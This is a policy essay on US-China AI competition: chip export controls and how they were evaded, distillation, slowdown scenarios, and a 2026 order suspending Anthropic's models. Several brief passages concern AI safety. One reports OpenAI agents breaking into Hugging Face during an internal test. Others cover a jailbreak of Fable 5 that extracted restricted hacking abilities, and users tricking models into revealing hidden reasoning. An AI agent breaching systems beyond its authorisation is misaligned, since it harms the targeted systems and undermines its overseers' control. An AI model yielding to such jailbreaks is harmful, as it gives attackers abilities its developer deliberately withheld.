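If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 20-fold a year, halving the Chinese developer's compute would delay it by less than three months, compared with more than seven months if the fall is threefold. Denying compute therefore works better when efficiency improves slowly. Part of the measured fall comes from followers learning from stronger models, so the leader has some influence over how quickly its lead shrinks.

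These effects matter differently for the two dangers. In a contest between states, it often matters whose model is better at the time. For example, an American hacking agent may have to beat a Chinese defensive one. The performance effect favours the side with more chips, so denying chips to a rival can keep it behind for as long as the controls work. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for an attack, and the access effect makes such a model cheaper every year, however large the American lead is.

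Open weights can spare a terrorist the cost of training a model. The open-weight GLM-5.2 ran at less than a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Fable 5, Hindustan Times reported in its article on China's AI moment. Larger models don't spread as easily. K3's weights are free, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few people own the sophisticated chips needed to run it. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for K3, more than some versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models.

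Scaling may also favour the leader more than the table shows. Epoch thinks much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few methods that work better with more compute. If so, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute would benefit less from them and wait longer.

### When progress speeds up

A lead of a fixed number of months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Fist and colleagues say that AI's abilities in software development double every seven months, while scaling01 thinks that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. A seven-month lead amounts to a factor of 2 at the first rate and about 3.4 at the second.

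Faster progress also brings the dangers sooner. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can handle tasks 16 times as long as today's best model can. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, American developers reach that point in 28 months and Chinese developers in 35. If it doubles every four months, they reach it in 16 and 23 months. The United States still has a seven-month lead, but everyone has a year less to prepare before the first dangerous model exists.

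But the lead may not stay at seven months. If it depends mostly on chips, faster progress shortens it, because the follower reaches the same level of ability sooner. Doubling the speed of progress in both countries would cut the 13-month lead that compute provides to 6.5 months, while the difference in ability would stay the same. If the delay comes mostly from the time it takes to copy a model, which may not shrink as quickly, the lead in months should shrink less and the difference in ability should grow.

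Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap in ability even if China is always seven months behind. Suppose new AI tools double the speed of American research, and Chinese developers build equally good tools seven months later. In those seven months, the Americans make as much progress as they used to make in 14, while the Chinese make seven months' worth. The gap grows from seven months of progress at the old speed to 14. Chinese developers then speed up too and can cover those 14 months of progress in seven, so they are still seven months behind.

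The lead in time would also grow if Chinese developers gained less from their AI tools, which seems likely. Parrack argues that an advantage in compute increasingly becomes one in speed, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI multiplied the pool of top research talent by 1,000. In the model, progress became only 25 times faster because there were too few chips to run all the experiments.

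Chinese developers could narrow this difference by using American models as research assistants. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) includes such help among the abilities China derives from the United States. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation, already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. A company that offers its best research tools to customers everywhere gives up some of the advantage those tools would bring.

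### What an American slowdown would do to China

According to tilmanr and Schaeffer, the present gap between the United States and China reflects both what Chinese developers can do alone and what they get from the United States. They argue that it therefore can't be used to determine whether China would keep its present pace and take the lead if the United States slowed down, as many people assume. ChinaTalk tried to separate the two factors in December 2026. It estimated that China was six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones so closely. It then considered two kinds of slowdown.

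The first restricts the inputs to AI development, for example by capping compute or limiting the use of AI in research. For moderate limits, the arithmetic above supports ChinaTalk's view that the United States would keep part of its lead, since halving American compute shortens that lead by at most about three months. The arithmetic doesn't support that view for severe limits. Cutting American compute by three-quarters would leave a fourfold advantage, equivalent to a lead of 6.5 months, which distillation could eliminate.

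The effect of a limit also depends on whether it cuts compute once or slows its growth. A single cut shortens the lead, which then stays constant if compute grows equally fast in both countries. If American compute stayed constant while Chinese compute doubled every year, the United States would lose another 3.25 months of lead each year. A permanent limit on using AI in research could be even more damaging, because the United States would give up the speed that Parrack expects its chips to provide.

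In the second kind of slowdown, companies keep developing models but test each one for longer before releasing it. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it. If following American models is worth six months of progress to China, and American companies delay each release by six more months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new material to learn from. American companies would lose some revenue, though their customers wouldn't necessarily switch to Chinese models.

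A release delay keeps a dangerous model away from criminals for longer, but it does much less to prevent loss of control, since the developer can still use the model and build its successor. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a delay in public release wouldn't have prevented it. ChinaTalk itself says that release delays are not pacing. Input limits slow the growth of the danger itself, but they reduce the lead more than release delays do.

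The case for release delays is weaker if developers can stop distillation in other ways. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese developers have already lost most of the data a release delay would deny them, and delaying releases by an extra six months would slow them much less. The defences would probably also have lengthened the lead by then, leaving more time for a slowdown.

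ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will be enough, especially in programming. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the files the model edits and the tests it runs. Chinese developers can collect these actions, check that the code works and use them for training. Programming matters for both dangers because a model that writes good code can help attack software and build its successor.

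Models already on sale are another problem for the argument that followers will slow down too. During an American slowdown, Chinese developers could go on learning from these models until they caught up, but they would have no such help in going further. Experts quoted by Hindustan Times compare China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude would make it difficult to surpass. A long slowdown could therefore use up most of the lead without China moving ahead soon afterwards.

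Zhang's ban also shows that Chinese companies can choose to depend less on American models. They distil largely because it is quick and cheap. If new American models came more slowly, they would have more reason to pay experts for training data and develop their own methods. That would take time, so a delay of a few months would probably catch them unprepared, but a slowdown of several years would let them adapt. A short American slowdown is therefore safer than its length alone suggests, but a safe short slowdown wouldn't show that a much longer one would also be safe.

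## Whether controls slow the rival

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, says they limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The controls therefore cover chipmaking machines as well as finished chips. Sellers need a licence, and until January 2026 BIS refused licences for the best AI chips by default.

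### How the limits changed

BIS rates a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making versions with slower data exchange, the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s.

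In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and lowered the limit to 1,600 for chips that pack enough processing power into a small area. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) noted press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under 2,400 and wasn't dense enough to need a licence. It was weak at training but had fast memory, which made it useful for running models. The US government restricted it in April 2025 and allowed sales again that summer.

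In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The plan had become known in July. By the time the rule appeared, Chinese companies had stockpiled enough memory for the next few years, Lennart Heim wrote in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

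### Ways round the controls

The biggest failure Heim describes was in manufacturing. American rules barred the Taiwanese company TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but a Chinese intermediary placed the orders and TSMC didn't check who was behind them. Huawei obtained about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, with as much computing power as roughly 1 million H100s. Estimates of chip smuggling at the time were only in the tens of thousands. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for chip manufacturers that January, after Huawei had obtained the dies.

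Later estimates of smuggling are much higher, at about a fifth of China's compute. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, in March 2026. Officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the company has denied wrongdoing.

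The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't blacklist it until November 2026. Bessent had complained that Commerce was too slow. Trump suggested that Commerce may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If so, the government delayed enforcement for diplomatic reasons, and more inspectors wouldn't have sped it up.

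Renting compute abroad, which supplies nearly a quarter of China's total, was legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover the service. A November 2026 rule now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed can fall under the rule if their use changes. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and reports its shipments.

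The limit of 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months, but 750 chips are far too few to train a frontier model of 2026. Several unconnected data centres could still run finished models for the same customer. The rule may also face a legal challenge, because BIS had earlier pressed Congress for a law giving it this power. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule can't have had its full effect by December.

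| Way round the controls | Open or known since | American response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 chips | November 2022 | New limits, October 2023 | 11 months |
| Memory stockpiling | July 2024 | Memory controls, December 2024 | 5 months |
| Megaspeed's suspected diversion | 2024 | Blacklisting, November 2026 | About 2 years |
| Rented compute | October 2022 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 4 years |

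Three of these delays were longer than the seven-month lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

### Signs of a shortage

Despite the leaks, Chinese developers are short of compute. Estimates of the American advantage range from about five to 16 times. The size of the gap doesn't show that the controls caused it, because American companies also have more money to spend.

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that compute cost Chinese companies about 60% more than it would have without sanctions. A company with a fixed budget could therefore buy only 62.5% as much compute. At 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of compute, it would lose about 2.2 months. The group also cites reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips. If the controls caused that difference too, because companies couldn't find enough good chips to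 buy, the controls would account for a 6.4-fold disadvantage in compute, or nearly nine months. The actual effect is probably somewhere between 2.2 and nine months.

Chinese executives have said much the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Liang had a reason to blame the Americans for his models' shortcomings. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in 2025 that his company's chips were a generation behind American ones, though he thought linking many of them together could make up for it. Ren's admission is more convincing because it could hurt Huawei's sales.

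CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by late October 2026, sellers in China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The H200 is an improved version of the H100. Buyers wouldn't pay so much if Chinese chips were as good. But Beijing's own import limits explain part of the price, since Washington had approved H200 sales by then.

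### What Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while AI Frontiers later estimated 805,000. The stock of TSMC dies, which will run out, may explain some of the difference.

Huawei's chips are also weaker. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate. The AI Futures Project calculated that a large Huawei system needed about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance, even with Taiwanese silicon and South Korean memory. Using Chinese parts would probably widen the gap. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that would have to replace TSMC, can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and are made only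 by the Dutch company ASML.

A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips, and their money pays for research and factories. But a ban on selling chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to fill those orders. China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, so the controls can't have caused the whole effort, but they have given Beijing a strong reason to hurry.

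### Good models and the missing comparison

A gap of only seven months doesn't show that the controls have failed, though critics cite the quality of Chinese models as evidence that they have. The effect of the controls is the difference between the present gap and the gap there would have been without them, which nobody can observe. The controls could be responsible for all seven months, if China would otherwise have caught up by now, or for none of them, if it would have trailed by seven months anyway.

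The estimates above suggest that the controls have added two to nine months to the lead. Nine months is longer than the whole measured lead, so at the top of that range China would be ahead without the controls. This is possible, but Chinese developers with plenty of chips might have relied less on distillation, so the effects are not simply additive.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appeared. Early reports said it had trained R1 for $6 million, but the AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the company's real costs closer to $1.6 billion. DeepSeek also bought many of its chips before BIS closed the H800 loophole. Its models show what a skilled company could do with a large stock of American chips, but they are weak evidence of what a company could do without them. Efficient methods still help Chinese developers make up for some of the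 missing chips.

Heim thinks it is a mistake to judge controls only by a rival's best models. Controls can't easily stop a single training run, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. Controls have a much larger effect on a country's whole AI ecosystem, which also needs chips to run experiments, support competing companies and serve customers.

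By his figures, the United States has 77% of the world's AI compute and China has 12%. If training a frontier model takes 5% of the world's compute, both countries can train one, but the United States then has 72% left for everything else and China has 7%. The American advantage is about six to one in total compute and about ten to one in what is left after training.

Controls therefore do more to limit a rival that wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces, or thousands of agents searching for software flaws at once, than to stop it from building one very dangerous model. But Heim may have underrated the effect on single models. He expected China to match American models during 2025, and by Epoch's measure it still hadn't done so a year later.

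### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was better than any Chinese chip but no longer Nvidia's best. In January BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China couldn't exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, laboratories there had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

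Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change, arguing that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. In April he called giving up the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia stood to gain, but the argument has some force, because Nvidia's sales in China take orders away from Huawei. Opponents replied that the chips would speed up China's military modernisation and shrink the American lead.

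Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, HeadTopics reports, but very few arrived. In July Chinese officials were still telling companies that they could get permission for limited quantities, perhaps under 200,000 in all, to train models. The officials wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips where possible, which suggests they considered domestic chips good enough for running models but not yet for training them. The first licensed deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American allowance was reportedly up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

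CNA, citing unnamed people, reported that by November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter to late October. Perhaps buyers hadn't yet paid for most of the chips, or there were fewer than reported.

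On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China and gave no reason. Jensen Huang, its CEO and chairman, had resigned days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the new rule on rented compute had appeared the day before. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026) reports that the board brought Huang back on 23 November, so the halt may not last.

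Both sides cite the episode as evidence for their view. Supporters of sales argue that Washington had already pushed China towards its own chips, so an offer that might have kept it dependent in 2022 came too late. Supporters of denial reply that Beijing won't accept dependence whatever the offer, so selling the chips only gives China compute. By RAND's ratio, 600,000 H200s would provide about as much compute as Huawei's estimated yearly output of 805,000 chips, even if all of those were 910Cs.

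The supporters of denial have the better case on this evidence. Chinese companies paid triple for the chips on the unofficial market while their government turned away most of the legal supply. Beijing seems willing to slow its own AI companies to build an independent chip industry, so American sales would give the United States little influence. But part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was Beijing's choice, which weakens the claim that American controls work so well.

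Beijing is also less strict about some American chips than others. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to sell without breaking the export rules. As it did with the H800 and H20, Nvidia is selling in bulk just below the limit.

### Stopping distillation

Chip controls and distillation are connected. CNAS points out that when a Chinese company uses an American model to write its training data, the work runs on American chips, which frees the company's own chips for other work.

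To find distillers, American developers check whether questions seem designed to extract reasoning in bulk, whether the customer's name, payment details and location match, and whether many accounts send nearly identical requests. Many developers also hide the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before its answer, because it makes especially good training material. Users can still sometimes trick a model into revealing it.

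Even if Anthropic's new defences work as well as it claims, distillers would still collect a lot of data. A 90% cut would reduce the 180 million messages it counted in five months to 18 million, more than in the campaigns that first caused alarm. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million. If these were as long as the messages in the earlier campaigns, they would contain roughly 17 to 45 billion tokens, about three to seven times as many as in the example solutions that DeepSeek's R1 probably needed. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the quality of the remaining data also matters and Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

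Distillers also adapt. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that a developer closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

No single company sees all of this activity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their questions with the developer. A distiller can spread its requests across several services so that each sees only a small part. Privacy and other legal rules make it hard for the companies to compare what they find. Once one Chinese company has copied a skill into an open-weight model, the others can distil that model without contacting an American company.

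Congress could make copying riskier. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that do it. Penalties would hurt a company that needs American chips, cloud services or customers, but they would have less effect on Chinese companies that Washington has already cut off from these things.

### Delay or permanent denial

The evidence gives little support for permanent denial, the aim of ensuring that China never gets frontier AI or the means to build it. Chinese developers keep matching American models after some months, and Beijing is willing to leave hundreds of thousands of good chips in storage to protect its own industry. The AI Futures Project, which strongly favours tighter controls, still expects China to make large numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s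 if it becomes strict.

The evidence for delay is much better. The delay is probably months for a single model and may be years for an independent supply of chips. Leaks do less damage to this aim, because a smuggled server shortens the delay only a little. Better enforcement is also cheap for the government. The group cites a CNAS proposal for $57 million of improvements, including a register of AI chips and random inspections, when BIS's budget was about $200 million. It thinks weak enforcement would let the American lead shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or beyond. Those dates are guesses, and they assume that AI progress depends mostly on compute.

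How long the controls delay China also depends on which ones Washington keeps. Allowing more chip sales gives China compute at once but takes customers from Huawei. Selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines would help Huawei and its suppliers for many years, and Washington couldn't take back what they learned from using them. A government that wants delay should therefore be more reluctant to lift controls on the machines than on older chips.

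## What restriction costs at home and among allies

Export controls reduce American companies' sales, and allies lose access to American technology or part of their own trade with China. Pacing would reduce AI developers' revenue. Some of these losses are much easier to measure in dollars than the security gained in return, but that doesn't mean the losses are larger than the gain.

### What suppliers lost when customers went on a list

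The best evidence on American firms comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York of what happens to an American supplier when BIS puts one of its Chinese customers on a restricted list. If the customer is on the main list, the supplier needs a licence to sell it certain goods, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

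The economists used a commercial database to match 732 listed Chinese companies, universities and institutes with their suppliers. From three years before a listing to three years after it, they compared affected suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to a listed customer. They also measured how far suppliers' share prices departed from what general market movements would predict, using 250 listings between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 suppliers.

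| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price | Down 2.5% within 20 days |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Cash flow | Down by 20% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Spending on buildings and equipment | No significant change |
| Bank lending | Smaller term loans, higher interest rates, shorter terms |

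The fall in share price cut the average supplier's market value by $857 million, or about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers.

Suppliers also gave up more business than the law required. They ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and started 60 to 68% fewer new ones. They probably feared that these customers would resell goods to a listed company, which can make the American seller liable. Within three years, the suppliers had not replaced this business with new customers at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies did better, because they replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones.

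These results are about lists of named buyers, so they don't measure the effects of the limits on chip performance that began in 2022. The $130 billion is the total one-time loss of value from 12 years of listings, not an annual loss. In the comparisons of revenue and jobs, Crosignani and colleagues also left out 17 cases in which a supplier's first affected customer mattered little to it. That probably makes the estimates somewhat larger, though they report similar but less precise results with those cases included. *Collateral Damage*, a memo from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), repeats the finding that suppliers didn't find new buyers, but it relies on the same study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

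Even $130 billion would be worth paying if it lowered the chance of a $13 trillion harm (about five months of American output) by one percentage point. Someone as worried about China as Bessent would call that cheap, while someone who thinks the listings barely slowed China would call it a waste. The study counts only the costs, so it can't settle which of them is right.

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the economists, accepts that controls reduce profits but argues that American firms' position relative to their competitors matters more. In its worst case, foreign firms fill the gap, China reaches the frontier sooner, and Chinese substitutes then displace American products around the world. The New York Fed study offers some evidence that foreign firms do fill the gap. Suppliers outside the United States that sold to listed Chinese companies saw their revenue rise, and the effect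 was stronger for those in allied countries. The cost to American firms is therefore easier to justify when allies impose the same limits.

### Nvidia's growth and the money for research

After the government restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter. But it kept growing, and in the quarter to late July 2026 it reported revenue of $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. It forecast $108 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre revenue from China. Its licensed Chinese sales that quarter were $2.4 billion, about 2% of the forecast.

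Nvidia might have earned still more without the controls. But when AI chips are scarce, it can usually sell a chip that can't go to China to someone else, so it loses little from the missed sale. If demand fell, losing the Chinese market would hurt much more. Many of the suppliers in the New York Fed study never had other buyers waiting, so Nvidia's experience is a poor guide to theirs.

Chip companies also argue that lost sales mean less money for research, which would eventually weaken the American lead. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia spent about a tenth of its revenue on research and development. At that rate, $8 billion of lost sales would have paid for $800 million of research. Nvidia's quarterly revenue then grew by about $49 billion in a year, which at the same rate would pay for nearly $5 billion more research each quarter. The argument is stronger for ordinary suppliers, whose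 cash flow fell by a fifth. However, the study's main results do not include research spending, and these firms did not significantly cut their spending on buildings and equipment.

### The satellite precedent

Opponents of controls often point to commercial satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American engineers helped investigate the failure. Many in Congress feared that the engineers' advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress ordered commercial satellites and their parts moved from the Commerce Department's controls on civilian goods with military uses to the State Department's stricter controls on weapons, and the change took effect in March 1999.

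The stricter rules applied to sales to allies too. A European company that put a single controlled American part into a satellite needed Washington's permission to send it to China for launch. The French manufacturer Alcatel, and later its successor Thales Alenia Space, began selling satellites advertised as free of such parts, and China launched several of them. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, put the American share of world satellite exports at 73% in 1995 and 25% in 2005.

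Some of that decline may have come before the rules changed, because the starting year is four years earlier. Demand for satellites also collapsed after the telecommunications bubble burst in 2000, and European manufacturers had become stronger competitors with government help. The market was also small, so in a year with 20 large orders, one contract was worth five percentage points of market share. The controls almost certainly lost American firms some business, because foreign companies openly designed products to avoid them, but nobody has shown that the controls caused most of the decline.

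Congress did not allow looser rules until January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control in late 2014, more than 15 years after they had left it. The ban on sending them to China stayed in place, which suggests Congress came to see the burden on trade with allies as the mistake, rather than the restriction on China.

An AI customer can switch suppliers much faster than a satellite operator, which may wait years for a new design. American AI companies could therefore lose foreign customers faster after a badly designed rule, but could also win them back faster if their models were better.

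### What pacing would cost developers

Nobody has measured what pacing would cost, since no group of companies has yet slowed down together. The loss would depend mainly on how fast a company expects to grow. For example, a hypothetical developer might have revenue of $60 billion a year and expect better models to raise that yearly rate by $3 billion every month. If its next models came two months late, its yearly rate would stay $6 billion below the old plan, so the delay would cost it about $6 billion over the following year, or a tenth of its present revenue. A company with the same revenue but half the expected growth would lose half as much.

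The actual loss could be smaller, because the developer can improve its existing products and use its spare chips to serve more customers. It could be larger if customers leave for good. A company that slows down alone risks losing them to American competitors. If all the leading companies slow down together, most customers have no better alternative and the revenue mostly comes later, although cheap Chinese models would win some of it. Coordination therefore reduces each company's losses from slowing down but, as Amodei's budget shows, uses up more of the country's lead over China.

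A long delay would also affect investors. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts spending on AI infrastructure by the largest cloud companies at roughly $725 billion in 2026. Much of that spending will pay off only if more capable models bring in new revenue. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the spending is a greater threat to the American economy than any restriction Congress might pass. If they are right that the industry is overbuilding, a slower pace could save some companies from bad investments, but it could also expose the overbuilding sooner.

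Customers would wait longer for useful products, and this may be the greatest harm from a long pause if AI turns out to speed up medical research. Developers' own behaviour suggests that a delay of a few weeks is bearable. Anthropic voluntarily postponed a training run even though it was about to list its shares.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying technology, but Fable had extra safeguards for public use, while Mythos was for a limited group of users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After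 Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, stayed available.

The government cited national security but published neither the letter nor its evidence. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that the warning came from Amazon, which said it had found a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

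Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, known flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company said no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, but it expected someone to eventually. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without the evidence, because a technique that worked on simple flaws could have been harmless or the first sign of a much broader weakness in the model's safeguards.

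The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce used its power to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, citing a law on emerging technologies and a rule on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

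Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce often sends such letters to stop sales of chips or equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one so broad. Because the order singled out Anthropic, some people suspected it was a punishment. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government's later request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

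Commerce withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Addington (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, reported that Fable 5 would return to the public the next day. Its users had been without it for nearly three weeks.

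The controls won the government some concessions. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic agreed to look harder for security risks, to work with the government on its future models and to report malicious use. A person familiar with the matter said the company had also added a safeguard against techniques for bypassing Fable's protections. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back. The government might have obtained most of this by negotiating first, but the threat of a shutdown probably made Anthropic agree faster.

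Anthropic doesn't object to the power to block unsafe models, which Amodei's proposed law would include, but it wants a legal process that is open, fair and based on technical facts. As one way to do this, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it. Customers could then see in advance which models they might lose.

### Foreign staff

The order also shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the models they were helping to build, Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for slightly longer. Graylin and Rosenwasser, citing the think tank MacroPolo, write that more than two-thirds of top-tier AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They add that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the laboratories' own engineers.

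The share of engineers who lost access was probably well below 70%, though Anthropic hasn't published it. An engineer born or trained abroad may now be an American citizen. According to Mayer Brown, the order covered "foreign persons", and American export law normally excludes citizens and permanent residents from that category.

The larger risk is that researchers leave, or never come. Two weeks without a model is unlikely to drive many away, and in Qian's figures most Chinese-origin researchers stayed at American institutions between 2019 and 2025. A permanent ban would be much more damaging, since researchers who can't use the best model can hardly help to improve it. Supporters of a ban can reply that foreign governments may pressure their citizens to steal secrets, especially those with family at home. That danger is real, but nationality is a crude way to identify who poses it. A laboratory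 can instead limit who may copy a model's weights and monitor everyone with access, including Americans.

### How foreign governments and competitors responded

European officials objected within days. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, who said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He said the shutdown showed again why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in publicizing disputes among allies, but News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) carried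 the same statement, as reported by the Austrian news agency APA.

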